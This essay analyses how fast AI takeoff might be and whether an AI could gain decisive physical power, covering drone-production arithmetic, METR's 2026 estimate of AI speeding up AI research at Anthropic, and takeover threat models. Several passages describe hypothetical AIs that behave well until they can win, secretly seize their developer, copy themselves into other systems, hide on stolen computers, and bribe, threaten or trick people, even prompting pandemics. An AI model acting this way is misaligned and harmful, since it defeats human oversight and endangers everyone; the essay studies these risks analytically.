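*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical cases to argue that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls one of his original key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version. It describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

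At 40 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 20 years of progress, assuming the lead stays at six months while everything else speeds up. If the rival's AI also works 40 times faster, it might copy each advance within a month, which would reduce the lead to about three years and four months of progress. The leader would also have to build whatever its AI had designed.

### Four times the output, 1.4 times the drones

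If production grows at a steady rate, a head start multiplies output by

2^(head start / doubling time)

If the leader's drone output doubles every three months, and its rival starts growing from the same level at the same rate six months later, the leader will make four times as many drones as its rival once both are growing. The leader's output will have doubled twice during its six-month head start.

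But armies fight with the drones they have, and both sides begin with some. In the table, each side starts with a million drones and makes 100,000 a month until its growth begins. The totals include every drone made, without subtracting losses.

| Months since the leader's growth began | Leader's drones | Rival's drones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 million | 1.6 million | 1.4 |
| 12 | 7.5 million | 2.9 million | 2.6 |
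| 24 | 111 million | 29 million | 3.9 |

After six months, the leader is making drones four times as fast as its rival but has only 1.4 times as many. Under Lanchester's square law, the rival could make up for this if its drones were about twice as effective, which better control might achieve. After two years, they would have to be about 15 times as effective. A head start in production therefore becomes decisive only if the rival waits or the leader can prevent it from catching up.

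Doubling every three months is also very fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. It found that physical output could double about once a year without any new technology. Today there would be nobody to staff the extra factories, but an automated economy could build robots to do it. If output doubles once a year, a six-month head start gives only 1.4 times the output, and a two-year head start gives four times.

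Growth would start even more slowly. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human mental work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Output of a single product can grow faster than a whole economy, because a country can move workers and parts into making it. Ukraine's drone output grew fast enough to double about every eight months between 2023 and 2024, and every 14 months between 2024 and 2025. A superintelligence running the factories might do much better, but it would still need motors and batteries. If the suppliers of those parts doubled output only once a year, drone production would soon slow to the same rate.

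### Winning by numbers or by stealth

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity without becoming superintelligent. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI can take far more computing than running it. He assumes that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job appears around 2036. Using a published estimate of how much computing it would need, he calculates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

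The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would be tens of millions instead, which is still larger than any army. The copies would also have to cooperate against people, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument.

Most of his AIs would run in a few large data centres that people could attack or switch off. They would therefore need a safe "headquarters" where they could run computers and build machines, perhaps on property that human allies had rented for them. Cold Takes suggests that people might themselves give AIs control of factories, robots and weapons because it was profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win.

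Another scenario relies on ordinary weapons, hacking and deception. An AI secretly takes control of the company that built it, copies itself into rival companies' systems, and encourages people to build robots for factories and armies. The scenario is modelled on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed everything was normal. The AI in this scenario must automate the economy before it defeats people, so that its computers keep running afterwards, and automating the economy is the harder of the two.

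Both stories plausibly explain how an AI could gain physical power without inventing miraculous weapons. But in both, people spend years building the machines before the AI takes them, so neither describes a quick rise from software to military dominance. Superhuman flying would help in any final attack but would do little to get the machines built.

### Building an army or borrowing one

Factories, materials and trials all take time, so a lead in software does not guarantee a lead in hardware. In an online debate with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a critic accepted that a hostile superintelligence might appear in a world much like today's, but argued that it would still depend on human industry. He said that technology that removed the need for long supply chains, such as molecular manufacturing, would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Each failed experiment would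 use up materials and time, unlike a lost computer game.

Byrnes replied that the AI wouldn't have to build its own industry at first. Within days or weeks, it could earn or steal a lot of money, break into nearly every computer system, and run copies of itself around the world. It could then get people to do what it wanted, such as preventing anyone from building a rival AI, by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. He also thinks it could have people release new pandemics, which wouldn't require drones. Others answer that biology is too unpredictable for even a very intelligent planner to get this right without testing.

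Byrnes and the critic then discussed a case in which everyone dies, leaving one brilliant AI with a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Byrnes argued that it could collect more chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from scrap. The critic, who had expected the AI to lose power within weeks when the electricity grid failed, conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. Byrnes agreed that the AI would take a long time to be able to make new chips by itself. They therefore came closer to agreeing that an AI could survive without people than that it could quickly replace human factories.

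The disagreement about speed depends partly on how much computing power a superintelligence needs. Byrnes assumes that each copy with human-level ability needs about one chip or less. An AI like that could hide on stolen computers almost anywhere. If it needed a whole data centre, it would have few places to hide, and the data centre's owners could switch it off.

Byrnes also assumes that nobody with comparable AI is defending the world's computers. If another superintelligence were fixing security flaws and tracing stolen money, a takeover within weeks would be much less likely. The critic's argument also has a gap, because industry would stop only if the workers did, and an AI that ruled through bribed or frightened people could keep power stations and factories running.

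An AI could not immediately buy an army with stolen money. At $400 each, $1 billion would buy 2.5 million small attack drones, more than seven months of Ukraine's total drone output in 2025. The AI could transfer the money in seconds, but manufacturers would need months to fill the order unless the AI could buy drones they had already promised to someone else.

Taking over existing drones would be faster than building new ones, but many are in boxes until soldiers charge and launch them. A superintelligence that hijacked 10,000 small attack drones at the front might win an engagement there, but the drones' short range would keep them from reaching a distant capital. Hijacking factories, power grids and command systems would give it more lasting power and wouldn't require superhuman piloting.

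Byrnes's reply is therefore a convincing answer to the claim that an AI must build factories before it can do serious harm, but it is a weaker argument that an AI could quickly acquire the millions of drones in Amodei's unbeatable army.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Until November 2026, most figures on this came from the companies that build AI. In June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic said these figures probably overstated the gain.

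Staff surveys are also weak evidence because people have trouble judging how much AI speeds up their work, according to research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its report, published on 5 November, estimates that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on a score that combines results from many tests, and it includes unreleased models.

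METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests also mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

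Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own survey, because METR could see the data and reach its own conclusions.

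Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If AI had sped up all the work of improving a model that much, progress should have sped up by far more than 1.9 times. By Amdahl's law, the two figures would be consistent if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, and some had used the newest models for only a few weeks.

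People were still in charge of the research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He agreed with many of its findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up that work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

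### From twice as fast to a takeoff

Progress at twice the old pace is far from a fast takeoff. If the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence would have taken ten years at the old pace, it would take five at the new one. Finishing in three months would require 40 times the old pace, so the speedup would have to keep growing.

Better algorithms let the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple test of whether this loop could sustain itself without more chips: doubling the research effort must at least double the quality of the algorithms.

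If doubling the research effort makes the algorithms only 1.4 times as good, the next round of research improves them by a factor of 1.2 and the one after that by a factor of 1.1, so the process fades out. If doubling the effort makes them 2.3 times as good, the next two rounds improve them by factors of 2.7 and 3.3, and growth gets faster until something else limits it, such as the number of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research leave both outcomes possible.

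In September, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He wrote this before METR's report, which was evidence of a larger effect than many people had expected. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

The most worried readers think a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI could be close. METR found no significant bottleneck to further acceleration in progress over the next year. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

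Extrapolating from one year at one company is a weak basis for such a date. AI progress has also sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress once without making each later improvement easier.

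By late 2026, an independent group had found that AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company, but nobody had shown that the acceleration could sustain itself without people.

Robotics was much less advanced. Binder puts current robot production at "near zero" compared with the tens of millions that factories might make within a few years of full automation. The Chinese company Unitree was already selling a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, but a cheap robot is of little use to an AI that can't yet run it well or buy it in large numbers.

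A later software takeoff could let a superintelligence gain physical power sooner after it arrives, if there were more robots to take over by then. In 2027, it would find few robots and would have to rely on people for most physical work. In 2040, if companies had put robots in most factories and warehouses, it could gain control of a large workforce much faster, unless people had used the extra years to make those machines harder to hijack.
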